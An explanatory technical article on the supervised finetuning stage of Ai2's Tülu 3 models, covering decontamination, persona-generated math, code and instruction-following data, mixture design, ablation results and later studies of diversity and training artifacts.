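# Persona-driven synthetic data and supervised finetuning mixtures in Tülu 3

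## The supervised finetuning stage of Tülu 3 and Dasigi's part in it

Tülu 3 is a family of large language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released in November 2024. Ai2 started with Llama 3.1, a set of models whose weights Meta had made public, and trained them further to work as assistants that answer questions, write code and decline harmful requests. This stage is called post-training. Ai2 first released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then one with 405 billion in January 2025. It published its training data and code along with the models, and Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) described the training method in *Tülu 3*. Pradeep Dasigi, a research scientist at Ai2, is one of the paper's 23 authors and presented the project in a talk in February 2025.

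Training began with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Ai2 used about a million prompts for this stage, some from public datasets and some that another model wrote from short descriptions of imaginary people.

### What supervised finetuning adds to a pretrained model

A pretrained model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, so it continues a prompt and does not reliably answer it. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The model may well have learned that the answer is Paris, but it has not been trained specifically to treat the question as a request.

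SFT supplies that reason through examples. Each one pairs a prompt with a response, and a fixed template adds markers that show where the user's turn opens and where the assistant's begins. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the prompt tokens do not count towards it. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper on the first Tülu, give the loss, which in slightly different notation is

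L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the prompt followed by those of the response, and p is the probability the model gives a token after reading all the earlier ones. The value of mⱼ is 1 for a response token and 0 for a prompt token, so only response tokens contribute to the loss. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which makes the whole response more probable given the prompt.

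Lambert and colleagues noticed early on that models trained with their own code scored below models trained on other setups, and they traced most of the gap to how the losses of several examples were averaged. If a batch has one response of 10 tokens and another of 190, averaging over all 200 tokens gives every token the same weight. But averaging within each response first, and then averaging the two results, gives a token in the short response 19 times the weight of a token in the long one. Common training software did this without warning whenever it split a batch into parts. Ai2 switched to a plain sum, as in the formula above, so that each response token counts equally however the software splits the batch.

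Supervised finetuning took little compute compared with pretraining. Lambert and colleagues made two passes over the data, with 128 examples per weight update. The 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 GPUs, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 50 hours on 64.

SFT is the second of four stages in the recipe on Ai2's project page. In the first, data curation, Ai2 gathered prompts from public datasets, generated new ones to fill gaps, and removed material that overlapped with its tests. After SFT, preference tuning trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts math problems and precisely worded instructions, and a program rewards the answers it can confirm as correct. The first Tülu, in June 2023, had only SFT on existing datasets. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023)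 released Tülu 2 that November in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, adding a new data mixture and preference tuning at up to 70 billion parameters.

In *Open General-purpose Language Model Adaptation*, the slides from his February talk, Dasigi (2025) describes a fairly modest role for SFT. It trains the model to handle chat-style input, including system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and multi-turn conversations, and to follow instructions well enough for later stages to build on.

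### Skills, benchmarks and the two sets of evaluations

Experience with the first Tülu had shown that no dataset was best at everything, so one overall score was not enough. When Wang and colleagues finetuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on examples of worked reasoning, its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 14.5% to 40%, but a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to open-ended requests over those of an older OpenAI model only 6% of the time. When they finetuned it instead on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, its math accuracy was 27%, and the judge preferred its answers 70.5% of the time.

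Ai2 began Tülu 3 by choosing the skills it wanted the models to have and benchmarks to measure each one. It divided the benchmarks into development evaluations, which it used to make decisions, and unseen evaluations, which it did not look at until development ended.

| Skill | Development evaluations | Unseen evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall | MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects); PopQA (facts about particular people, places and works); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU); GPQA (graduate-level science questions) |
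| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied tasks); DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage of text) | AGIEval English (questions from exams for people) |
| Math | GSM8K (grade-school word problems); MATH (competition problems) | DeepMind Mathematics (computer-generated problems) |
| Coding | HumanEval (short Python functions); HumanEval+ (the same functions, tested more thoroughly) | BigCodeBench (tasks that draw on many software libraries) |
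| Instruction following and chat | IFEval (constraints that a program can check); AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests with a model as judge) | IFEval-OOD (52 constraints that do not occur in IFEval); HREF (open-ended requests, with human-written responses to guide the judge) |
| Safety | Six tests of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | None |

The split guards against fitting the data mixture to particular benchmarks. A team that tries dozens of mixtures and keeps whichever scores best will drift towards the quirks of the benchmarks it uses, even if no test question enters the training data. A benchmark that didn't influence those choices measures the model more fairly.

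Dasigi reported that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 83.2 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but 27.8 on IFEval-OOD. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct also fell, from 88.0 to 34.5. He suggested that much of the field's progress on IFEval may be overfitting. The new constraints in IFEval-OOD could also be harder, and the drop alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ai2 could keep the unseen benchmarks out of its own decisions but could not control whether Meta or anyone else had tuned on them, so comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between versions of Tülu 3. The unseen benchmarks also include none for safety, a gap that matters because Dasigi listed weak generalization in safety among the project's lessons.

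### Decontamination

Decontamination means removing training examples that overlap with test questions. Ai2 had run into such overlap while working on Tülu 2, when Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback, the public dataset they used for preference tuning, contained prompts from TruthfulQA. They had to leave that benchmark out of their comparisons.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues compared test questions only with the prompts in the training data, since language models had rewritten many of the responses and the original wording would be gone. In multi-turn conversations, they compared everything the user had typed. A token in a test question counts as matched if it is part of an 8-gram (a run of eight consecutive tokens) that also occurs in the training prompt. A test question and a training prompt overlap if at least half of the question's tokens match that prompt.

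Here is an invented test question: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 75 of the rolls before noon. How many rolls does the baker have left?" Counting each word or number as one token, it has 25. Suppose a training prompt is identical except that the baker sells 60 rolls. The 11 tokens before the changed number and the 13 after it all lie inside shared 8-grams, so 24 of 25 tokens match, or 96%. If the other two numbers also change, the opening breaks into fragments shorter than eight tokens, which don't count. The 13 tokens after the last number still match, giving 52%, just enough for the rule to flag the prompt. If "noon" also becomes "lunch", only the closing eight-word question matches, and the overlap falls to 32%. The rule doesn't flag this last version, although it is recognizably the same problem.

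The alternatives to matching 8-grams had worse faults. An exact match of the full prompt would have missed even a copy with one changed number, and Dasigi called that method too strict. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Comparing them could in principle catch a paraphrase, but the team found it hard to tell a disguised copy of a test question from a different question of the same kind. Any two word problems about a bakery will have similar embeddings, and a math dataset should contain word problems. Matching 8-grams was a compromise between the two methods, and it suits math and code, where a copied problem often differs from the original only in its numbers or names.

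Lambert and colleagues applied a second threshold to whole datasets, treating a dataset as contaminated if its prompts overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any one benchmark. For HumanEval, which has 164 problems, that meant four or more overlapping problems. The team discarded any dataset that was contaminated with an unseen evaluation. If the overlap was with a development evaluation, it discarded the dataset when it could do so without noticeably hurting the model, and otherwise deleted only the overlapping examples.

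Those deletions were sometimes large. NuminaMath-TIR, a public collection of math problems with solutions that use Python code, lost 11.3% of its examples. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, lost 5.4%. (These are percentages of training examples, whereas the 2% threshold is a percentage of test questions affected.) The overlap in WildChat evidently arose because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots, and Dasigi singled out datasets of real conversations as especially prone to overlap.

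The procedure leaves some contamination in place because it misses paraphrases and allows a few copied questions in any dataset below the 2% threshold. It also could not check the text Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1, because Meta has not published it. It is best read as a check on the data Ai2 added, and for that purpose it is much more explicit than what most developers disclose.

### Dasigi's role and his case for open recipes

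The paper's contribution list names Dasigi under evaluation and decontamination, release management, and mentoring, but not among the people who developed the SFT model. He is the second-to-last author, a position that computer scientists often give to senior researchers, and is not one of the seven people the paper marks as core contributors. It would be wrong to call him the author of the SFT recipe, though he may have influenced it as a mentor.

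Descriptions of his job are consistent with this. LLMpeople's *Pradeep Dasigi*, a directory entry from March 2026 that cites his homepage, describes him as a research scientist at Ai2 who focuses on post-training, but doesn't credit him with any particular part of Tülu 3. Underline's *Pradeep Dasigi*, a speaker biography, calls him a senior research scientist and lists his interests as efficient data curation, robust learning algorithms and fair evaluation.

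He was also the third author of the first Tülu paper and a co-author of the second. He co-wrote two datasets used in Tülu 3. DROP is one of the development benchmarks, and CoCoNot is part of the SFT mixture and teaches a model which requests it should not comply with. The bibliography dblp lists him as last author of HREF, whose four authors all worked on Tülu 3. HREF and IFEval-OOD, the two unseen tests of instruction following, were not used in development decisions, but both came from Ai2 rather than from outside researchers.

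In the February 2025 talk, Dasigi started from the premise that raw pretrained models are not safe or robust enough for public use. Every model that people talk to has been adapted in some way, and he argued that the adaptation procedures need to be fully open. Meta, for example, released both the raw Llama 3 and the Instruct version, but not the data used to turn the first into the second.

Nathan Lambert, the paper's first author, wrote in his launch post, also titled *Tülu 3* (2024), that open recipes had kept pace with the companies in 2023 and then stalled. A year after Tülu 2, public projects still relied on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 examples, while Meta had a post-training team of about 200 people. Ai2 aimed to beat Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models, and in November 2024 Lambert reported that Tülu 3 had done so at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

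Dasigi also argued on scientific grounds that a large project tests whether ideas are useful in practice, and that an open one lets researchers report what failed. He named two methods that Ai2 had explored but left out of the final recipe: rejection sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the best, and process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A company that publishes only its finished model leaves others to repeat such attempts.

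This seems to me the stronger half of his case, since openness alone does not make a model safe.

Anyone can rerun Ai2's finetuning, but not Meta's pretraining of Llama 3.1 or OpenAI's training of GPT-4o, the closed model that wrote many of the new prompts.

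## How personas were used to generate math, code and instruction-following data

The public datasets left gaps in math, coding and precise instruction following, the skill that IFEval measures. A stronger model could write the missing examples, but models tend to repeat themselves when given the same prompt many times. Sampling tokens at random varies the output somewhat, but Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, judged that this variety is usually limited. A large, varied dataset therefore needs almost as many different prompts as examples.

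Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab compared three ways to vary the requests used to generate synthetic data. One is to include an existing example in each request and ask for something new based on it, but the results rarely differ much from the examples. Naming a topic, such as compound interest, avoids that problem. However, someone has to compile the topics, which is feasible for school mathematics but not for everything that people might ask a chatbot. They proposed adding a persona, a one- or two-sentence description of an imagined person. When asked for a math problem with a moving company driver in mind, a model wrote about whether a truck would need to refuel on a 200-mile route, and when the persona was a chemical kinetics researcher, it wrote about how fast a compound decomposes. Almost any request can include a persona, so the same list of personas can be used for math, code and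 ordinary chat.

### How Tencent built Persona Hub

Ge and colleagues gave a language model passages from RedPajama v2, a large public collection of web text, and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A clinical guideline on injections for children led the model to infer a pediatric nurse who gives the injections and keeps the children safe and comfortable. Detailed passages produced detailed personas; a page of linear algebra, for instance, led to a mathematics enthusiast reviewing vector spaces and linear independence.

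Young children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew leave little trace on the web. To include people like them, the team asked the model who might be closely related to each existing persona. For example, a nurse led to a chronically ill child, a colleague who helps families through medical procedures, and a sales representative who supplies the clinic. The team repeated this step six times, based on the idea that six acquaintances are enough to link any two people.

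This produced billions of descriptions, many of them nearly identical. The team removed near-duplicates in two passes, first comparing the descriptions' words and then their embeddings, and each time discarded descriptions with a similarity above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. After the team also filtered out low-quality descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained. Ge and colleagues note that this is about 13% of the world's population, but the figure counts descriptions, and the 0.9 threshold allows fairly similar ones to remain.

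In a test of the method, GPT-4 wrote one math problem from each of 1.09 million personas, without being shown any examples, and GPT-4o wrote the solutions. The researchers set aside 20,000 problems for testing and finetuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the remaining 1.07 million. The finetuned model scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about the same as a GPT-4 Turbo preview from January 2024 (64.5%). Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version had scored 49.6%, possibly under a different grading method.

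Accuracy on MATH kept rising as Ge and colleagues added problems, which suggests that the later problems did not just repeat earlier ones. But the team did not train a second model on a million problems that GPT-4 had written without personas, so the effect of the personas can't be separated from that of the rest of the method, including training on a million worked solutions by a much stronger model.

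### The three pipelines in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues used about 250,000 of Persona Hub's personas, or roughly one in every 4,000. In each pipeline, they asked a model to write a prompt for a given persona, then requested the response separately. The invented prompts below use the pediatric nurse to illustrate all three pipelines.

For precise instruction following, the team started from the 25 constraint types in IFEval and wrote one or two example prompts by hand for each, 33 in all. They then gave GPT-4o a persona, one of these examples and a constraint, and asked it to write a new prompt that suited the persona and included the constraint. Given a nurse persona and a ban on commas, it might write: "Explain to a nervous six-year-old what happens during a flu shot. Do not use any commas." A second request gave GPT-4o this new prompt and asked for a response that satisfied all its constraints.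 The pipeline produced 29,980 pairs of prompts and responses, about 900 for every handwritten example.

The instruction-following data started from IFEval's constraint types, which tied it closely to one of the development benchmarks. Decontamination could not remove this link because it checks for shared wording, not shared kinds of task. Training on these 25 types may explain part of Tülu 3's drop on IFEval-OOD, but not the similar drop of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta trained before this dataset existed.

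The math pipeline gave GPT-4o a persona but no example. Advanced problems had to be ones that "only top talents" could solve, specific to the persona and with no more than two sub-problems. An easier problem for the nurse might be: "A child receives 40 mg of a drug every six hours, and half of the drug in the body disappears between doses. Once the level has settled into a steady pattern, how much is in the body just after a dose?" The answer is 80 mg, because half of that is gone after six hours and the next dose replaces it. GPT-4o then had to solve the problem step by step and end with fixed wording that gave the final answer, followed by "I hope it is correct." Ai2 also generated grade-school and algebra problems, but the paper's appendix does not include those prompts.

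For code, GPT-4o was prompted to assume the persona and ask a Python question on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. The question had to be one that a beginning or intermediate programmer could solve, and it had to specify the input and expected output. The nurse might ask for a function that takes a list of appointment times and returns every pair less than 15 minutes apart. The response had to contain only the function.

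| Dataset | Pairs | Example in the request for a prompt | Model that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | One of 33 written by hand | GPT-4o |
| Advanced math | 149,960 | None | GPT-4o |
| Grade-school math | 49,980 | None | GPT-4o |
| Algebra | 20,000 | None | GPT-4o |
| Python | 34,999 | None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o |

The last entry reflects a contradiction in the paper. In the section on generating prompts, Lambert and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the Python programs, but in the section on the SFT data, they write that GPT-4o produced the responses to the persona prompts. The first statement is perhaps more likely to be correct, because it is more specific: the same passage lists GPT-4o for math and a different model for code. The paper does not confirm which is right.

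The five datasets contain 284,919 pairs in total, and 77% of them are math. There are more pairs than personas, so at least some personas were used more than once.

### Unchecked responses and the later filter

Lambert and colleagues do not describe checking whether these responses were correct or followed the constraints. If a prompt forbids commas but GPT-4o's explanation of the flu shot contains one, training on that response makes the model more likely to use a comma after such a prompt.

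Instruction following would have been the easiest of the three to check, since the constraints came from a benchmark that uses a program to grade them. Running each function would have caught crashes in the code, but catching wrong results would have required test cases with known outputs. Math is harder still to check, because a newly generated problem has no existing answer key.

For Persona Hub, Ge and colleagues had two math experts examine 200 of the harder problems, and the experts rejected 7 (3.5%) for faults such as missing or contradictory conditions. At that rate, about 5,000 of Tülu 3's advanced problems would be faulty, though Ai2 used a different prompt and a newer model. The experts judged only whether the problems made sense, not whether GPT-4o had solved them correctly.

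Ge and colleagues also checked the solutions to the 20,000 problems they had set aside. They generated two more solutions to each problem, one with GPT-4o writing a program and one with GPT-4 Turbo, and kept the problem only if at least two of the three solutions agreed, which left about 11,600. The 42% they discarded is not an error rate, because a proof has no single answer to compare and two solutions in different formats may look inconsistent. The 1.07 million training problems came from the same process but were not filtered this way. Qwen2-7B still improved after training on them, so a model can evidently learn a good deal from solutions that include a fair number of mistakes.

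Ai2 later filtered its persona math while building OLMo 2, a family of models it pretrained itself. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the SFT data for the 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions included an advanced or grade-school persona problem only if a model reached a majority answer in five attempts. For example, if five attempts at the nurse's drug problem give 80, 80, 40, 80 and 40 mg, the majority answer is 80 mg and the problem is kept. If they give 80, 40, 60, 120 and 80 mg, no answer has a majority and the problem is left out.

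The stated purpose was to prevent training on incorrect answers, which voting does only partly. It filters out careless errors, which differ from one attempt to the next, but if the model misreads a problem the same way three times, voting selects the wrong answer. It also removes hard problems more often than easy ones, which is a drawback in a dataset meant to be hard.

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 did not get the filtered data. Their mixture had 939,104 prompts, and the filtered one had 866,138. The difference of about 73,000 includes prompts that Ai2 removed for mentioning a date cutoff, so it doesn't show how many math answers were bad. Ai2 had noticed that those prompts were associated with invented cutoff dates and with responses that opened "As an AI language model". It has not published an error rate for the original math solutions. Ai2 also added about 230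 million tokens of persona math towards the end of OLMo 2's pretraining.

### Traces of the generation prompts

Correct responses can still teach a model something unintended if thousands of them share the same form. GPT-4o had to end each advanced math solution with fixed wording that included the sentence "I hope it is correct." In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in more than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples and showed that the finished model had learned to end two-part math answers with it.

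*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same sentence by a different method. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often label, such as "math" or "list". In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to appear with a feature for hope in the responses. The researchers read the examples behind this odd pairing and found the sentence. When they tested the trained model, it could add the sentence to coding answers too, more often when the question had several parts and involved a character.

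Both of those triggers fit the persona pipeline. The request for advanced math allowed up to two sub-problems, and a problem written for a persona often includes a character, like the driver with his truck. The model seems to have learned to associate the sentence with the way persona problems are written, and not only with math. Murray and colleagues attribute such behavior to the way developers assemble training data from separate blocks, each with its own patterns of wording. They studied Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning, so these patterns had persisted through both training stages after SFT.

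The sentence is harmless, but it was easy to find only because it is so odd. A less obvious habit, such as always assuming that a word problem has a tidy answer, could spread the same way unnoticed.

### Whether personas made the data more varied

Personas were meant to make the data more varied, and the evidence that they did is mixed. Ge and colleagues took pairs of personas with known similarity, had a model write one problem for each persona, and measured how similar the two problems were. The problems were generally less alike than the personas. Even for personas with a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. The problems became more alike when the prompt also specified a subject, such as finance and probability.

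The Persona Hub paper concludes that its personas can keep data diverse even at a billion examples, which goes further than its test supports. The test compared problems in isolated pairs, but in a collection of a billion, each problem could resemble any of the others.

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared Tülu 3's instruction-following prompts with two sets of prompts written by people. The Tülu 3 prompts were less diverse on all five measures. One measure was how much the text could be compressed, since repetitive text shrinks more. The Tülu 3 prompts compressed by a factor of 3.20, compared with 2.58 and 2.47 for the human-written sets and 2.84 for Persona Hub's own instruction prompts.

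Part of this gap probably comes from the task itself. Ai2's prompts have to state constraints, and there are only so many ways to forbid commas or demand three paragraphs. That would also explain why they are more repetitive than Persona Hub's prompts, which have no such constraints. GPT-4o's output might have been even more repetitive without personas, so the comparison with human writing does not show that personas failed.

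A second experiment by Kambhatla and colleagues included a condition without personas, although it measured responses, not prompts. Two large models answered 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, with a detailed persona, or with a shortened one ("a PR manager" in place of a PR manager with particular expertise in influencers). Detailed personas lowered DeepSeek-V3's compression factor from 2.36 to 2.27, and short ones lowered it to 2.30. Both kinds lowered Llama 3.3 70B's factor from 2.77 to 2.71, but the model repeated long phrases across its answers more often than it did without personas. Limiting the length of the answers without using a persona helped Llama more, lowering the factor to 2.57.

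So personas helped a little, and the extra detail hardly mattered. Kambhatla and colleagues also found that answers for detailed and short personas became more alike as prompts got longer, and concluded that a detailed prompt overrides the persona. This evidence is indirect for Tülu 3, because Ai2 used personas to vary the questions and not the answers. But it raises doubt about whether Ai2 needed a billion detailed personas to choose from, or whether a long list of occupations would have worked nearly as well.

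None of these measures can show whether two math problems differ in their mathematics. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a linguist studies 100 conversations. "How are you?" occurs in 60, "Thank you" in 45 and both in 20. The task is to find how many contain at least one of the phrases, and the answer is 60 + 45 − 20, or 85. If the conversations were replaced with patients and the phrases with two vaccines, the problem would suit the pediatric nurse. Its words and embedding would change considerably, but a student would solve it with the same calculation.

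A persona with mathematical expertise can change the mathematics in the problems a model writes. When Ge and colleagues gave a model the persona of a professor who specializes in group theory, it wrote problems asking for proofs about subgroups and symmetries, which personas of nurses and linguists had not elicited. They found that personas of math professionals tended to produce harder problems in general. The choice of personas may therefore matter more than their number for a math dataset.

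Other developers have since changed where the personas come from. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron Personas* describes synthetic personas that follow real distributions of demographics, geography and personality traits. The company uses them to seed training data for its Nemotron models, including data for general chat, tool use and safety refusals. This corrects for the web's uneven coverage of people, which Tencent had tried to address by generating new personas from their relationships to existing ones.

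## How the data mixture was chosen, and what removing each part showed

The 284,919 persona pairs make up 30% of the 939,344 prompts in the final SFT mixture. They supply two-thirds of the math data, a quarter of the code data and all of the data aimed specifically at precise instruction following.

| Skill | Prompts | Share | From personas | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 334,252 | 36% | 219,940 | OpenMathInstruct 2, NuminaMath-TIR |
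| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | 34,999 | Evol CodeAlpaca |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | 0 | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant, 24 prompts with handwritten responses |
| Safety and noncompliance | 110,983 | 12% | 0 | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% | 0 | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Languages other than English | 100,000 | 11% | 0 | Aya |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3% | 29,980 | None |

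These shares only roughly indicate each dataset's influence, because Ai2 summed the loss over response tokens, which gave longer responses more weight. A dataset of long worked solutions therefore has more influence than its number of prompts suggests, while FLAN v2, a collection of older language-processing tasks that often need only a few words in reply, probably has less.

### From lagging skills to one mixture

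Lambert and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 on the Tülu 2 data and looked for skills where it lagged behind the best models. For each of these skills, they gathered public datasets, generated new data and trained specialist models, ignoring all other benchmarks. The best specialist's score was a rough upper bound for the general model on that skill. If a math specialist scores far above the general model, the general model could learn more math from the available data, and changing the proportions of the mixture may help. If the two score about the same, raising the math score requires better data.

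They then combined the specialists' datasets and revised the result over several rounds, adding datasets for weak skills, dropping weaker datasets and shrinking the largest. They cut OpenMathInstruct 2 from almost 22 million problems to 50,000 and WildChat from 241,307 conversations to 100,000, but included each of the 24 prompts with handwritten responses ten times. Two late rounds of decontamination lowered the scores slightly. Compared with the Tülu 2 data, the final mixture raised the average score on the development benchmarks from 48.3 to 60.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 63.6 to 72.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

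Ai2 did not use a formula to set the proportions, and the paper does not report every version the team tried. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) credit Tülu 3 with a large step towards transparency but complain that open recipes still often omit the experiments behind their mixing ratios.

### Four removal experiments

Once the mixture was final, Lambert and colleagues ran four ablations, each time removing one part of the data and retraining the 8-billion-parameter model. The first eight rows below are development scores, and the last four are scores on the unseen benchmarks.

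| Benchmark | Full mixture | No WildChat | No safety data | No persona data | No math data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
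| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Average of 5 unseen | 29.9 | 28.8 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 23.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

Removing WildChat lowered ten of the twelve development scores, most of all AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests. This fits Dasigi's summary in his talk that real conversations with strong models are "helpful almost across the board". The fall on BigCodeBench amounts to six tasks, though it looks steep because Ai2 used a hard subset of only 148.

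Removing the safety data, by contrast, lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and changed no other development score by more than two. Lambert and colleagues call safety "orthogonal" to the other skills, meaning that a developer can add this data without losing much on the others.

### What the persona data added

Without persona data the average fell by 1.5 points, and IFEval accounts for all of the drop. IFEval fell by 19.2 points, which lowers the average of the twelve benchmarks by 1.6, while the other eleven scores rose slightly on net. *LIFT* (2026), a later paper on instruction following, reports that IFEval has 541 prompts, so the model failed about 100 more of them without persona data. The persona instruction-following data is 3% of the mixture, yet it seems to have raised the average far more than the 255,000 persona pairs for math and code.

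For code, the two HumanEval scores fell by 1.7 and 2.4 points, or about three and four problems out of 164. The BigCodeBench score differed by one task. The persona code may have helped a little.

The case for the persona math is weaker. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K dropped when they removed the persona data, but their table shows it rising from 76.2 to 76.8. MATH did drop, from 31.5 to 30.1, but the model scored 23.5 with no math data at all. So about 114,000 public problems seem to have added 6.6 points, and about 220,000 persona problems (along with the other persona data) another 1.4. DeepMind Mathematics, which Ai2 had not used in development, follows the same pattern, with scores of 23.3 without math data, 31.8 without persona data and 32.3 with everything.

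Public data apparently accounted for most of the improvement in math, but the order of the comparison matters, because if a model learns much the same thing from both sources, whichever is added second will seem to contribute little. Ai2 did not report a run with persona math alone. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2-7B learned a great deal from persona problems, which suggests that such data can be effective by itself, though in Tülu 3 it may have been redundant with the public data.

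On IFEval-OOD, which tests constraints that do not occur in IFEval, the model scored 17.6 with the persona data and 18.0 without it. The same data added 19 points on IFEval. This suggests that the low IFEval-OOD scores reflect overfitting rather than just a harder test. Difficulty could explain a low score, but it doesn't easily explain why the data helped so much on one test and not on the other. The IFEval-OOD score also had room to improve, since preference tuning and reinforcement learning later raised it to 24.3.

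In slides, Dasigi describes persona-based synthesis as "very useful for targeting new skills" and later says that the data mix "overfits to IFEval". The second claim is better supported. The first holds for obeying IFEval's 25 types of constraint, and perhaps slightly for code, but there's little sign of it in math.

### Dataset size and random seeds

Removing data also shortens training. With two passes over the data and 128 examples per update, the full mixture gives about 14,700 weight updates, and the mixture without persona data gives about 10,200. The amount of data affects scores even when its proportions stay the same. When Lambert and colleagues trained on smaller samples of the mixture with the same proportions, the average score rose with sample size up to the full mixture, with large gains on GSM8K. Dasigi gave this as the reason for using about a million prompts. A cleaner test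 would have replaced the persona data with an equal amount of other data.

This flaw doesn't undermine the two main findings. Removing the math data took out even more examples, 36% of the mixture, but lowered IFEval by only 2.2 points, so the smaller size can't be the main cause of the 19-point fall. For math, a smaller dataset should have exaggerated the value of the persona problems, yet they still made little difference. Size may explain why TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, unexpectedly rose from 46.8 to 48.9 when Ai2 removed the persona data, since scores on that test fell as the amount of data grew.

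Ai2 also removed all five persona datasets at once. It is reasonable to guess that the IFEval gain came from the instruction-following set and the coding gain from the Python set, but no experiment isolated the effect of either set.

Scores also vary by chance. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, so changing it gives a slightly different model from the same data. Five seeds at 8 billion parameters gave average scores from 59.8 to 60.1. The ablations use the best of these five as the full-mixture score, which favors the full mixture by about 0.2 points if Ai2 trained each reduced version only once. All four drops in the average are well above the 0.3-point spread between seeds.

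A single benchmark score is noisier than an average of twelve. If the benchmarks' errors were independent, each score would vary about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as much as the average, or by roughly one point. By this rough estimate, the changes of 0.6 on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH are close to what a new random seed could produce.

Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model with different seeds scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, a spread of 2.6 points. Ai2 ran these ablations only on the smaller model, where all four drops in the average were smaller than that spread. Seed variation could easily have hidden such drops in single runs of the larger model.

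### Persona data in preference tuning

Ai2 also tried persona data in the next stage, where the model trains on pairs of better and worse responses. For instruction following, GPT-4o rewrote a persona prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the rewritten prompt became the worse response in the pair. For example, if the original prompt asked for a comma-free explanation of a flu shot, the rewritten prompt might allow commas, and an explanation with commas would be the worse response. This produced 19,890 pairs.

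When Lambert and colleagues added these pairs to a basic preference mixture, both the IFEval score and the overall average rose. Persona pairs for math and code didn't improve the math and code scores and slightly lowered the average, so the team left them out. Persona math data had also made little measurable difference in SFT.

Even the instruction-following pairs lowered the average in a fuller mixture, from 62.27 to 61.99, though they improved IFEval. Ai2 kept them for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the 70-billion-parameter one.

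### Later tests of the mixing proportions

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, including Dasigi, tested whether Ai2's proportions were better than chance. They undid most of the downsampling of the Tülu 3 sources, which gave a pool of 4.8 million examples. They then used several methods to select about 939,000 examples each and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection.

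Their own method, RDS+, starts with sample questions from each benchmark. It runs these and every training example through a pretrained model and compares the model's internal representations of them. It then cycles through the benchmarks, adding the closest remaining example for each, until the dataset is full.

| How the examples were chosen | Average of 7 tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's mixture | 73.3 | 74.3 |
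| At random from the pool | 74.6 | 81.2 |
| At random, balanced across sources | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| RDS+, with samples from the seven tasks | 76.1 | 77.6 |
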